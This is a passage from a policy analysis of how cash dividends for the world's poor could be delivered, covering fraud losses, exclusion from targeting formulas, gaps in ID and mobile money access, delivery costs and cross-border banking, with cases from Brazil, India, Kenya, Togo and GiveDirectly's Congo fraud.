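Brazil's government has recovered very little. In 2025 it was still asking about 177,000 families to return 479 million reais, which is less than 1% of the auditors' estimate. It had good reason not to pursue poorer recipients, many of whom had spent the money on food and could not repay it. A funder should therefore treat money paid to the wrong people as lost. Brazil's losses may have been justified because the payments reached 50 million people in the first month of a pandemic. A windfall dividend would rarely be so urgent, so its managers could spend several months checking the list of recipients before the first payment.

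Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, had similar trouble without a pandemic. In 2024, a few months before a state election, it started paying 1,500 rupees a month (about $18) to women from families that earned less than 250,000 rupees a year. More than 20 million enrolled. In July 2025 the responsible minister, Aditi Tatkare, said the state had suspended payments to about 2.6 million recipients who appeared ineligible. Some families had enrolled too many women, some women already received other benefits, and more than 14,000 recipients were men. Officials could have caught the men before the first payment by checking the sex on their identity records. Tatkare also promised to resume payments to anyone who turned out to qualify, so the 2.6 million are suspected errors and, like India's deletions, may include many people entitled to the money.

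Kenya's Inua Jamii programme pays 2,000 shillings a month (about $15) to people over 70, households caring for orphans, and people with severe disabilities. The country's auditor-general has questioned payments to recipients who had died and money left uncollected at the banks that deliver it. Banks can return uncollected balances, but cash that a relative withdraws after a pensioner's death is much harder to recover, and a programme for people over 70 will always have many people on its list who died recently.

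### When staff control the phones

Cash programmes that bypass governments can still lose money to corruption. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes how its own employees stole from a cash programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, even though programmes of this kind are among the most closely monitored.

Recipients normally register a SIM card with an independent mobile money agent. In the eastern province of South Kivu, the nearest agent was often far away, and militias made the journey dangerous, so GiveDirectly let its enrolment staff register the cards. Some staff kept the cards they had registered in recipients' names and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments started in August 2022, the money went to accounts in the recipients' names, but the thieves held the SIM cards. Mobile money agents and former employees helped them move the cash.

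As safeguards, GiveDirectly had a separate audit team visit recipients and a call centre phone them. The conspirators recruited people in both teams, who suppressed complaints from families that had received nothing. They also chose the most remote villages, where people were least likely to complain. In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another Congolese programme that had not yet started paying, which led GiveDirectly to stop the payments in South Kivu.

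GiveDirectly's final loss from its Congolese operations was just under $1.2 million, which it points out was 0.8% of the $144 million it delivered worldwide that year. The loss was severe for the programme itself. Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* compares the $900,000 first reported stolen with the programme's two-year budget of $7 million. Thieves took the first five months of payments from about 1,900 of the 5,191 families. Some families had borrowed against the money they expected and were still in debt long after the theft was discovered, according to The African Mirror's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*.

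Digital records helped investigators trace the money from the stolen SIM cards to other accounts, but by November 2023 GiveDirectly had recovered only $11,500. It restarted payments in February 2024, one village at a time, and promised to repay the defrauded families from its own funds. Its staff can no longer register SIM cards without extra controls, and people can now report misconduct through an outside hotline.

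GiveDirectly's *Fighting fraud in Uganda* describes an earlier fraud, after which the charity considered making payments itself in some places because it couldn't adequately control the people who handed out the cash. In Congo, though, its own staff had too much control. A programme seems safest when different organisations enrol people, pay them and check on them, since a thief then has to corrupt staff at several organisations at once. A windfall fund could hire a local university or a rival charity to do the checking by phoning a random sample of recipients.

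GiveDirectly's other loss figures are low. GiveDirectly (2021) estimated that it lost 0.23% of its payments to theft, bribes and impostors in the first part of that year. Few charities publish such figures, and GiveDirectly deserves credit for doing so. But the figures include only losses that its own teams detected or estimated, and the South Kivu fraud went unnoticed for five months because members of those teams took part in it.

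### What a universal payment would change

A universal payment would end false claims of poverty, although the Brazilians who hid their income and the better-off families in Maharashtra would still receive money. The main benefit would be that officials could no longer sell places on the list of the poor. In the Andhra Pradesh subdistricts without smartcards, 7.5% of new pensioners said they had paid a bribe to start receiving their pension.

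If payments went to everyone, officials could still invent recipients, and would no longer need to make them look poor. But auditors could compare the number of recipients with the population. If a district has 100,000 residents and 110,000 recipients, something is wrong. Programs for the poor are harder to check this way because nobody knows exactly how many poor people a district has. The comparison requires a recent census, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed one in 1984.

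Real people can also enrol twice, and an identity number alone does not prevent this. In India's gas scheme, the CAG found thousands of connections that shared an Aadhaar number or a bank account. The information needed to catch these duplicates was already in the computers, but nobody had acted on it.

If 1% of recipients die each year and nobody removes them from the payment list, almost 5% of the payments will go to dead people after five years. Many African countries register only a minority of deaths, so a fund could not rely on official records to learn who has died.

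Agents could still demand a cut. Drèze notes that fingerprint checks do little to stop an Indian ration dealer from giving a family less grain than it is owed, because the family still has to scan a finger to get any. He attributes much of the progress against corruption in the ration system to public awareness of what people are entitled to. A universal payment helps here because everyone in the village is owed the same sum and can compare what they got.

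The Andhra Pradesh pensions are probably the best guide to how much a well-run flat payment would lose. At their loss rate of 3% to 6%, delivering $318 billion would cost about $328 billion to $338 billion. A weaker state could lose considerably more, especially if it enrolled people as fast as Brazil did. Regular checks that recipients are alive would reduce the losses, but recipients too ill to travel to a check could lose their payments.

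## Who is left out

A programme can miss poor people even if none of its money is stolen. Some are not on any list. Others are listed, but an official or a formula wrongly excludes them. Still others qualify but cannot collect the money, perhaps because a fingerprint check fails or they have no phone.

Paying everyone would eliminate errors in deciding who is poor, but a payment that is universal in law could still miss many of the poorest people because they lack identity papers or a way to receive money.

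### People without papers

About 800 million people, or one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). The number was about 1 billion in 2017. *Why women lack ID* (Women's World Banking, 2026) reports that more than half of the people without ID are children whose births were never registered, and that 412 million live in sub-Saharan Africa. A dividend for adults would therefore need to reach fewer than 400 million people without ID, while one that included children would need to reach all 800 million.

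In the Global Findex, a survey of about 145,000 people, the World Bank (2025) found that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an identity document. But the share is below 70% in eight African countries: the Republic of Congo, Guinea, Mozambique, Niger, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. Women are often less likely than men to have a document. In Niger, 43% of women have one, compared with 63% of men. The gap between men and women is now more than five percentage points in nine countries, down from 15 countries in 2021.

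In the same survey, 47% of women without a document in the countries with the widest gaps said they had none because the registration office was too far away, and 42% because they lacked the papers needed to apply, according to Women's World Banking. At least 90 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, and people whose parents never registered them may need other documents to get a birth certificate. In addition, 155 countries require an ID to register a SIM card. In Uganda, 79% of adults without an ID had difficulty buying a SIM, which they would need for mobile money.

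Programmes can accept evidence other than documents, such as the word of a neighbour or village elder. When India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, it allowed approved "introducers" to vouch for people without papers. By 2015 only about 0.03% of enrolled people had used one. Perhaps few Indians lacked papers, or those who did rarely heard about the option. Allowing undocumented people to enrol does not guarantee that they will. A charity that visits every house in a village will find more of them, though it can still miss herders, homeless people and anyone away that week.

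### How often a poverty formula is wrong

A proxy means test, which guesses living standards from things like roofs and goats, starts with a detailed survey of a few thousand households. The statistics office uses the survey to fit an equation such as:

log(consumption per person) = *a* + *b*₁ × (iron roof) + *b*₂ × (number of goats) + … + error

Field workers then collect the same facts from many more households, and the programme pays those whose predicted consumption is below a cutoff. The error term covers everything else that affects consumption, such as a father's illness or money from a daughter in the city.

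The facts used to predict a household's living standards typically explain around half of the variation in them, which leads to large errors when a programme has to pick out the very poor. If predictions and true living standards (both in logarithms) follow a bell curve, a programme that pays the fifth of households with the lowest predictions misses 43% of the truly poorest fifth.

Real data give similar results. Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde, in *Targeting the Poorest* (2011), tested the method on household surveys from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. When a programme could cover a fifth of the population, the method missed between 44% and 55% of the poorest fifth. These are best-case figures, because they assume that every household is interviewed and the survey data are recent. In practice, field workers skip houses and registries go years without an update.

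Paying more people leaves out far fewer of the poorest. In the bell-curve example, a programme that pays the 40% of households with the lowest predictions misses only 17% of the poorest fifth. On a fixed budget, though, each household gets half as much as it would if the programme paid only the lowest 20%. Wider coverage is one reason simple payments sometimes do well. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle compared methods in nine African countries in *A Poor Means Test?* (2018) and found that, for the same budget, a basic income reduced poverty as much or almost as much as standard formulas did. Even the better rule that Sahoo and colleagues designed would pay nothing to some poor families whose houses make them look better off.

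Neighbours know about illness and debts that a formula does not capture. In *Targeting the Poor*, Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. Some villages used a formula, and others held meetings to rank households from richest to poorest. Judged by household consumption, the formula misclassified 30% of households and the meetings 33%. Villagers were still happier with the meetings' choices, partly because their idea of poverty included more than consumption. It is less certain that meetings would stay as honest with large yearly dividends at stake.

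### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began in 2020. Its government created Novissi, a cash scheme that people joined by dialling a short code on any mobile phone. Novissi first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified by the occupation on their voter registration. Occupation was a poor guide to need in the countryside, where most people farm.

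To find poor people there, the government worked with GiveDirectly and a group of researchers. One algorithm estimated the wealth of small areas from satellite images of features such as roofs and roads. The government used these estimates to choose the 100 poorest of the country's nearly 400 cantons (small administrative areas). The researchers also interviewed several thousand phone users about their living standards and trained a second algorithm to predict those standards from patterns in phone records of calls, texts and mobile data use. Novissi then paid applicants in the 100 cantons whom the algorithm predicted to be living on less than $1.25 a day.

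Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues (2022) checked these choices against survey data in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The phone method made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than the government's other options, which would have selected whole areas. But it made 9–35% more than methods that rely on a full social registry, which Togo did not have. These percentages are relative, so if selecting whole areas had missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would have missed between 47 and 58.

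Novissi was a modest improvement on a crude alternative, but it still missed about half of the people it was meant to reach. Its great advantage was speed, since nobody had to visit millions of homes during a pandemic. The comparison also makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because it covers only people with phones. A woman who borrowed her husband's phone had no phone record of her own, and anyone without a voter card could not enrol.

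Administrators of a permanent dividend would have time to survey households, so there is less reason to accept these errors. With regular payments at stake, villagers who learned that heavy phone use made them look rich might also make fewer calls or buy a second SIM card. Phone records look more useful for targeting the first payments after a sudden disaster than for deciding who gets money year after year.

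### Office workers who lose their jobs to AI

A register of the poor would be particularly bad at finding people who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a customer service agent in Nairobi lives in a house with a tiled floor, a fridge and a television. A formula predicts that her family lives on $8 per person per day. Her employer replaces her with an AI system, and a year later the family has spent its savings and lives on $2.50. It still has the tiles and the fridge, so the formula still predicts $8.

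Someone who needs help may be missing from the register, since governments often survey only poor districts. Even if field workers did visit her, they might not return for several years. The formula for identifying poor households relies on possessions that people build up slowly, so it works best for long-term poverty and barely detects a sudden loss of income.

Payroll and tax records can help identify people who lost jobs to AI, because they show when an employer stopped paying someone. But they would not cover a freelance translator who was paid from abroad, and they cannot establish whether someone lost a job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager. Unemployment insurance could supply an existing list of people out of work, but the ILO estimates that only about one in six unemployed people worldwide receive unemployment benefits, and the share is far lower in poor countries.

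To pay displaced workers in Kenya or the Philippines, Anthropic's fund would have to take applications and check them against payroll data, much as Brazil did in 2020. A universal payment of $27 a year would reach a displaced worker in Nairobi automatically, but it would replace very little of her salary.

### People without accounts or phones

People selected for a cash transfer need a way to receive it. Worldwide, 79% of adults have an account with a bank, a similar institution or a mobile money company, up from 51% in 2011. Of the 1.3 billion adults without an account, 55% are women and 52% come from the poorest two fifths of households in their countries. Payments sent only to existing accounts would therefore miss poorer people more often than richer ones.

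Many of the 1.3 billion adults without an account would be easy to add. About 900 million of them have a phone, according to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025). In sub-Saharan Africa, 80 million adults without an account already have a phone, an identity document and a SIM card in their own name, which is usually all they need for mobile money. Many people say they have no account because they have too little money to put in one, and a regular dividend would remove that reason. The roughly 400 million adults with neither an account nor a phone would be the hardest to reach.

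Women in low- and middle-income countries are five percentage points less likely than men to have an account, but the gap varies widely by region. The Better Than Cash Alliance, a UN-based partnership that promotes digital payments, puts the gap at 12 points in sub-Saharan Africa and 15 in the Middle East and North Africa. In India, men and women are equally likely to have an account.

Women in these countries are also 7% less likely than men to own a phone, according to *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report* puts the number of women without one at 385 million. In Pakistan the gap fell from 37% to 27% in a year, according to Hussain's *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%* (2026). Apps exclude more people than text messages do. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports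 that 595 million men do not use it either. This seriously limits any worldwide dividend that depends on smartphones, including one based on proof of personhood.

An account in a woman's name may not give her control of the money. In South Asia, almost one in five adults who got a government payment in a bank account relied on a relative or friend to collect it. That person may just be better at using a cash machine, or may keep some of the money. In the Middle East and North Africa, women with phones are twice as likely as men with phones to say someone else sets rules for their phone use. These women would all appear to have access in a survey or payment file.

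### What fingerprint checks did in Jharkhand

Checks that prevent theft can also keep people from getting money they are entitled to. The clearest measurement of this trade-off comes from food rations in Jharkhand, in eastern India. Each month, poor families could buy subsidised grain from a local shop, typically 5 kilograms per person at one rupee a kilogram. The state supplied the grain, but the shop's dealer could sell some of it at the market price and record that families had taken it.

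In 2016 Jharkhand began requiring a family member to scan a finger at the shop, where a machine checked the print against the Aadhaar database. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied ten districts with about 15 million recipients. A lottery chose 87 of the districts' 132 blocks to get the machines first. The other 45 got them later, and the researchers surveyed households in both groups.

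On their own, the fingerprint checks did not measurably reduce leakage. The state kept sending each shop the same amount of grain whatever the machine recorded, and dealers could still give families less than their full ration. The average family received about as much grain as before but spent 17% more, in money and time, to collect it. Among the 23% of families who had not linked anyone's Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the value of the grain received fell by 10%, and the share who received nothing rose by almost three percentage points.

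In July 2017 the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. If a shop had received 100 sacks and its machine showed that families had taken 85, the dealer should have had 15 left, so the state would send only 85 the next month. Many dealers had already sold the leftover grain, so they now had too little for everyone and passed part of the shortage on to families.

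This "reconciliation" reduced leakage substantially, but it also cut poor families' rations. Those cuts made up 22% of the reduction in grain deliveries in the blocks that had received the machines early and 34% in the others. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million genuine recipients lost access to their benefits at some point. The state suspended reconciliation within months.

Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi rightly object that summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown biometric checks reduced leakage. The lottery tested only the fingerprint checks, which did not measurably reduce leakage. Leakage fell with reconciliation, which the state introduced everywhere at once, so the estimate depends on comparing the months before and after. The fall was abrupt enough that coincidence is unlikely, but some of the saving may have been temporary, because the state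 was reclaiming grain that should have built up in shops since 2016.

Jharkhand could have caught thieves without harming families by sending full rations and recovering the missing grain's value from dealers' commissions. A cash programme could make the same mistake if it gave an agent only as much cash as last month's fingerprint records justified. The agent would run short, and the people at the back of the queue would get nothing.

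### Wrong accounts and deleted names in India

When India sends a benefit to an Aadhaar number, the money goes to whichever account a bank last linked to it, and the recipient may not know which one that is. In 2017 the phone company Airtel opened payment accounts for customers who thought they were only verifying their SIM cards. About 1.9 billion rupees (roughly $30 million) in gas subsidies for some 3 million people went to these accounts instead of the recipients' usual ones. Airtel agreed to return the money after an outcry. Until people complained, these payments would have looked successful in the government's records.

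A payment can also fail because the spelling of a name differs between two databases. Since January 2024, India's rural jobs programme has required workers to receive their wages through Aadhaar. The monitoring group LibTech India found at the time that about one in eight active workers still lacked the links they needed. Even a working account may be little used. The World Bank found that 16% of account owners in India have an inactive account, compared with an average of 4% in other low- and middle-income countries.

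Deletion from the rolls is more serious, because a deleted worker can no longer ask for work. In the autumn of 2025, officials were asking workers to verify their identities again through a phone app. LibTech India found that states removed about 2.7 million names between 10 October and 14 November, compared with about 1.5 million in the previous six months. Around 600,000 of the 2.7 million had recently worked in the programme.

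Drèze and Khera have argued for years that Indian administrators' faith in technology harms poor people. In their view, theft through false identities was never the main problem in most programmes, so compulsory biometric checks prevent little theft, and they cause many failures. They want simpler ways to prove identity and an alternative for anyone whose check fails. They also point to deaths in families who had lost their rations. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after officials cancelled her family's ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

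The government replies that Aadhaar payments still reach workers who change banks, whereas payments to an old account number bounce. It also says that states remove workers from the rolls only after verifying that they have died, moved or enrolled twice, and that more than 99% of active workers have linked their Aadhaar numbers.

The linking rate can rise without anybody gaining access to the programme. If 90 of 100 workers have linked their numbers and officials delete the other ten, the rate rises to 100%. The government has a good point about changing banks, and many deletions are surely correct, but the linking rate cannot show how many.

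### How small failures add up

Suppose that a payment has to pass four steps. A person has to be on the list, pass an identity check, have a working account and be able to collect the cash. If each step works for 95% of people, and failing one step makes nobody more likely to fail another, the share who get their money is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Almost one person in five gets nothing, even though each step has a high success rate. A 5% failure rate is realistic or even low for some steps. In 2018 the head of India's identity authority told the Supreme Court that 12% of Aadhaar checks for government services failed, although many of those people would have succeeded if they had tried again.

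The same people tend to fail several steps. A woman without an ID, for example, often has no SIM card and therefore no mobile money. If the same 5% of people failed every step, the programme would still reach 95%, but if an entirely different 5% failed each step, it would reach only 80%. Overlapping failures therefore raise the share of people who get paid, but they make exclusion much more unequal.

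For a more realistic case, suppose that 10% of people are old, remote or undocumented, and each step works for 68% of them. Each step works for 98% of everyone else, so the average is still 95%. The programme now reaches 85% of people overall:

- 92% of the majority get their money (0.98⁴);
- only 21% of the disadvantaged group do (0.68⁴).

It also matters whether the same people miss payments each month. If a random 5% of recipients fail to collect each month, almost everyone gets most of the year's money, although only 54% receive all twelve payments. If the same 5% fail every month, those people get nothing all year. The monthly success rate is 95% in both cases, so a funder should also ask how many people have gone several months without a payment.

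The calculation also affects which improvements are worthwhile. Improving one step from 95% to 99% raises the total only from 81% to 85% in the independent case. A better ID check achieves little for the disadvantaged group if members of the group still have no phone. A mobile team that issues documents, registers SIM cards and opens accounts in one visit would help them much more than three separate campaigns. The SIM cards and the audits should still be controlled by different organisations, to prevent the kind of fraud GiveDirectly suffered in Congo.

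### Which countries could pay people now

Account and phone ownership roughly indicate which countries could pay a dividend soon. The table uses the World Bank's 2024 survey figures, and its cutoffs are a matter of judgement. In the top-row countries, at least 85% of adults have an account. In the bottom-row countries, fewer than half of adults have an account and fewer than three quarters own a phone. The middle row contains the rest, plus Pakistan.

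| Readiness | Examples (adults with an account, adults with a phone) | Main task before paying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Could pay nearly everyone now | Thailand (92%, 92%), Kenya (90%, 93%), China (89%, 97%), India (89%, 66%), Brazil (86%, 92%) | Find the people still missing and provide another way to collect |
| Could pay many | Ghana (81%, 88%), Uganda (73%, 79%), Nigeria (63%, 84%), Indonesia (56%, 80%), Malawi (50%, 59%), Bangladesh (43%, 82%), Pakistan (27%, 63%) | Open tens of millions of accounts, and issue IDs where they are scarce |
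| No usable national system | Ethiopia (49%, 58%), Democratic Republic of the Congo (39%, 54%), Madagascar (24%, 46%), Chad (21%, 53%), Niger (15%, 54%) | Provide documents, phones and cash-out points, or deliver cash by hand |

"No usable system" here means no system that could pay most adults. Pakistan is not in the bottom row, despite its low account ownership, because its government paid nearly 15 million families in 2020. It can check fingerprints where people collect cash, so recipients do not need an ordinary account. Ethiopia runs a large cash and food programme for poor rural families, but it covers only a small part of the population.

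India's place in the top row is debatable. If 16% of its account owners have only inactive accounts, about three quarters of adults have an active one. The government can still deposit money into many of the inactive accounts, and a dividend would give people a reason to start using them again. Digital IDs can also go unused. In Viet Nam, 70% of people own one, but fewer than 20% have used it, according to Eichholtzer.

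The countries in the middle row have very different problems. Bangladesh has few accounts but many phones, so it could probably expand fast. Uganda has more accounts, but its shortage of identity documents would delay enrolling the remaining people. In Malawi, GiveDirectly's work in two districts suggests that an outside organisation can pay nearly every adult in an area where phones are scarce, though it has to visit people and supply many of the phones.

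The survey did not cover Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan or Yemen. War and weak government make it difficult to pay people in all four, although Somalis use mobile money widely. A funder would need to assess such countries district by district.

Countries in the top row still have to find many people who lack accounts. In India and China, 11% of adults have no account. That is more than 100 million people in each country, far more than all the adults in Niger, Chad and Madagascar combined.

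## What delivery costs and how money crosses borders

Reaching people whom payment systems now miss will cost more than paying people who are already registered. A programme has to find people, enrol them, pay them and handle their complaints. Governments that already run large cash programmes do most of this very cheaply.

### What governments pay

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that a one-off registration campaign costs $1–3 per household. They cite costs of just over $2 in Brazil and $2.30–2.70 in Pakistan, and a projected $1.74 in Malawi for a round of 785,000 households. If a family has five members and its registry entry stays useful for five years, Pakistan's cost comes to about 10 cents per person per year. Identity documents cost extra. India's Aadhaar cost a little over $1 per person, but a small country cannot spread the cost of the computers and software over a billion people.

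Payment fees vary more. India pays a flat half rupee, or about half a US cent, for each wage transaction in its rural jobs programme. Two banks and the operator of the central switch share this fee, and India allows payment service providers another 1%. The Philippines negotiated a fee below 1% with its bank, while Pakistan pays 3%, probably because its agents check fingerprints and hand over cash. Pakistan's fee would be 66 cents on a monthly payment of $22, and about $9.5 billion a year on $318 billion. At India's flat fee alone, twelve payments a year to 847 million people would cost less than $60 million.

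Handling complaints takes a lot of staff time and is easy to leave out of a budget. According to GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk and Ethics Report* (2026), the charity paid 439,000 people in ten countries that year and received about 985 reports of scams, more than twice as many as in 2024. Most of the scammers used WhatsApp to pose as its staff. GiveDirectly also recorded 1,772 safeguarding cases, meaning suspected abuse or harm, or about four for every 1,000 recipients. At that rate, a programme for 847 million people would have 3.4 million cases a year. If each took one working day, the programme would need about 15,000 full-time investigators.

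### What charities pay, and why the ratios differ

In each village, GiveDirectly has to build much of what a government already has. Its staff hold a public meeting, go door to door to check local leaders' lists of residents, and register everyone who agrees to take part. They send 20–30% of the money first and the rest a month later, then phone each recipient to ask whether it arrived. GiveWell estimates that about 85% of the programme's total cost reaches recipients as cash, with a likely range of 80–90%, so delivery costs about 18 cents per dollar received. A budget of $1 million reaches some 3,300 people, including children, which puts the delivery cost at about $45 per person.

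Other published figures for GiveDirectly differ. GiveDirectly UK's *Trustees’ Report for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024) states that 88 cents of each dollar donated for standard campaigns reaches recipients. GiveDirectly's *Sending cash to remote communities* (2019) reports that 71.5% of the total cost of a programme for very isolated places reached recipients, which means delivery cost about 40 cents per dollar received. Nearly everyone there collected their money, though many travelled a long way to do so. GiveDirectly also advertises an overhead rate of 11%, but this covers costs such as fundraising and management, and each charity decides what to include.

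Estimates of Bolsa Família's administrative costs are usually 5% of spending or less, but they are not directly comparable to GiveDirectly's 15% because the two figures cover different costs. Brazil's municipalities employ the social workers who interview families and update the registry, and federal grants cover only part of that expense. Brazil also issued identity documents and built a state bank for other reasons, so Bolsa Família's budget does not include their cost.

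The size of the payment matters even more. GiveDirectly's delivery cost of about $45 per person comes to roughly $176 per household, or 18 cents per dollar transferred if the household receives $1,000. If the transfer were $250 and required the same staff, phones and visits, the cost would be 70 cents per dollar. Bolsa Família also pays the same families every month, so it spreads the cost of registering them over several years, while GiveDirectly usually pays a household only once.

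Even in war zones, aid agencies sometimes report that most of a cash programme's budget reaches recipients. In 2015 the High Level Panel on Humanitarian Cash Transfers, a group of experts convened for the British government, cited evidence that about 85% of cash programmes' budgets in Somalia went to recipients, compared with 35% for food aid. The difference is plausible because food has to be trucked past checkpoints. But these ratios don't account for what people lose after they receive the aid. In 2023 a UN inquiry found that landowners, officials and other "gatekeepers" in Somalia were taking part of the aid that displaced people had received, in some cases as much as half.

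A funder who ranked programmes by these ratios would favour large payments in accessible places. GiveDirectly points out that some of its more expensive programmes reach more vulnerable people, but it also calculates that raising the share delivered from 75% to 80% in a $1 million programme could provide cash for another 100 people. Programmes should publish the cost per person in dollars alongside the percentage, so that funders can work out what a payment of a different size would cost to deliver.

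### Why small payments are expensive

Suppose that delivery costs a fixed $5 per person per year plus a fee of 2% of the money. If *D* is the yearly dividend in dollars, the delivery cost per dollar received is:

0.02 + 5/*D*

The second term shrinks as the payment grows. The middle rows of the table below use low and high estimates of what promised AI philanthropy could give each person in extreme poverty.

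| Yearly dividend | Cost of delivering it | Cost per dollar received |
|---|---|---|
| $27 | $5.54 | 21 cents |
| $44 | $5.88 | 13 cents |
| $118 | $7.36 | 6 cents |
| $264 | $10.28 | 4 cents |

$224 billion comes to $27 each if it is split among everyone alive, or $264 each if it goes only to the 847 million people living below $3 a day. Delivering it to everyone would cost about $46 billion, compared with less than $9 billion for the poorer group. The $37 billion difference could pay for extensive surveys to identify the poor, since registering a billion households at $3 each would cost $3 billion and the results would last for several years. On delivery cost alone, it makes little sense to send a small payment to everyone, even though targeting would miss many of the poor.

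If the delivery cost has to come out of the $27 itself, each person receives $21.57. Someone due $264 would still get about $254.

The fixed $5 is an assumption, and it adds far more to the cost than the fee does. A $15 phone that lasts three years costs $5 a year by itself. In India, where most adults already have an identity number and a linked account, the fixed cost might be less than $1, which would bring the cost of delivering $27 down to about 6 cents on the dollar. Rich countries could add the payment to their tax or pension systems for very little. People who need documents, a phone and several visits would cost the most to reach, and they are also the people for whom $27 would matter most.

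Paying less often helps too. A funder could let a small dividend build up to a useful size and pay it every two or three years. But people would then wait longer for money they need now, and more of them would move or die between payments.

### Is M-Pesa good enough?

Matthews thought so, and he is probably right in much of Kenya. Under Safaricom's 2023 tariff, withdrawing between 2,501 and 3,500 shillings from an agent cost 52 shillings. At 129 shillings to the dollar, the woman in western Kenya would pay 40 cents, or 1.8%, to withdraw her monthly $22, which adds up to $4.84 a year. If she received and withdrew the whole $264 at once, she would pay 197 shillings, or $1.53.

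Withdrawal fees take a much larger share of very small payments. A universal dividend of $27 a year comes to $2.25 a month, and withdrawing that amount would cost 29 shillings, or 10% of the payment. A recipient could let the balance build up or spend it directly from her phone, and a funder could add the fee to each payment. Governments can also add to the cost, as Uganda has done since 2018 with a 0.5% tax on mobile money withdrawals.

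Cash shortages depend mainly on timing. GiveWell reports that Kenya has about 334,000 mobile money agents. If roughly 30 million adults each received $22 on the same day, agents would need an average of almost $2,000 each. Kenyan agents already handle about $5 billion a month in deposits and withdrawals, so they could probably supply another $660 million if the programme spread the payments over several weeks. Agents in villages far from a bank branch would find this harder, because they have to travel to fetch notes, at their own expense and at some risk of robbery, and earn only a small commission.

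Outside Kenya the number of agents can be much lower. Dividing each country's population by GiveDirectly's estimate of agents gives:

- Rwanda, one agent for every 97 people;
- Uganda, one for every 100;
- Kenya, one for every 162;
- Mozambique, one for every 1,400 or so.

The figures overstate agent coverage in all four countries, since a shopkeeper who works for two phone companies may be counted twice and some registered agents rarely trade. Coverage also varies widely within each country, which the figures don't show, because agents go where customers have money.

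A phone with a working account is of little use in a village without network coverage. GiveDirectly supplies phones and sometimes arranges for governments to issue identity documents before enrolment, but says that many villages still struggle to use mobile money. It did get cash to more than 2,100 families in Madagascar 18 days after a cyclone in 2026, despite what it describes as near-zero digital infrastructure. But that was a single delivery, and the charity may not be able to do the same every month for millions of families.

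Kenya's other weakness is its dependence on one company. Safaricom has around nine tenths of the country's mobile money customers. When its system fails, as it has several times in recent years, most of the country loses access to mobile money. A funder with millions of recipients also has little choice but to accept Safaricom's prices. But the company has an interest in staying on good terms with regulators, and in March 2020 it dropped the charge for sending up to 1,000 shillings after talks with the president and the central bank. A windfall fund could reduce the risk by letting recipients choose between Safaricom's M-Pesa, its smaller rival Airtel Money and a bank account. This would cost a little more to run, but the fund could switch people to another provider during a long failure.

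### From an American fund to a Kenyan village

Dollars sent to Kenya mostly stay in the United States. A Kenyan bank keeps a dollar account at a large New York bank, known as its correspondent bank. When the fund sends $22 million, the New York bank adds that sum to the Kenyan bank's account, and the Kenyan bank credits the programme with shillings in Nairobi. The Kenyan bank can then sell the dollars to the central bank or to an importer who needs to pay a foreign supplier. The programme moves its shillings into the bank accounts that back M-Pesa, and Safaricom issues the same amount of electronic money for the programme to pay out.

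A bank in a smaller or poorer country may not have an account in New York, so its dollars have to pass through another bank, perhaps in Johannesburg or London. Each bank along the way adds a fee and another set of checks. Payments into Africa are also slower. Only 26% of large payments between banks arrive there within an hour, compared with 74.2% in North America. These figures are from a November 2026 report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, as summarised in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026). A day's delay hardly matters for a yearly dividend, but the money may not arrive at all if one of these banks stops passing payments on.

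Banks must check who their customers are and look for signs of money laundering. American banks must also refuse to deal with anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion in penalties for moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A correspondent account for a small bank in a poor country might bring in a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so many large banks have decided that such accounts are not worth the risk. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose.

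Somalia shows what happens when banks close the accounts of money transfer companies. Its people depend on these companies, which need bank accounts abroad. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of the largest, Dahabshiil, and in 2015 a Californian bank that handled much of the American business closed the accounts of Somali money transfer companies. The companies found other routes, including carrying cash by air, which is harder to monitor than a bank transfer. The Atlantic Council's *Faster, cheaper, safer?* (2026) argues that progress on one goal for international payments can undermine another. Strict checks that push money out of banks are an example.

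The fund would also have to screen recipients against sanctions lists. If it checked a million names and one in a thousand wrongly matched, staff would have to clear 1,000 people by hand, many with common names and no recorded date of birth. Sending recipients' names abroad for checking may be illegal. In a 2026 survey cited by 日本時事新聞, 39 jurisdictions, almost half of those that answered, required companies to store certain data inside the country, and eight of them had no legal way to send it out. An American fund might therefore need local auditors to check the names inside the country.

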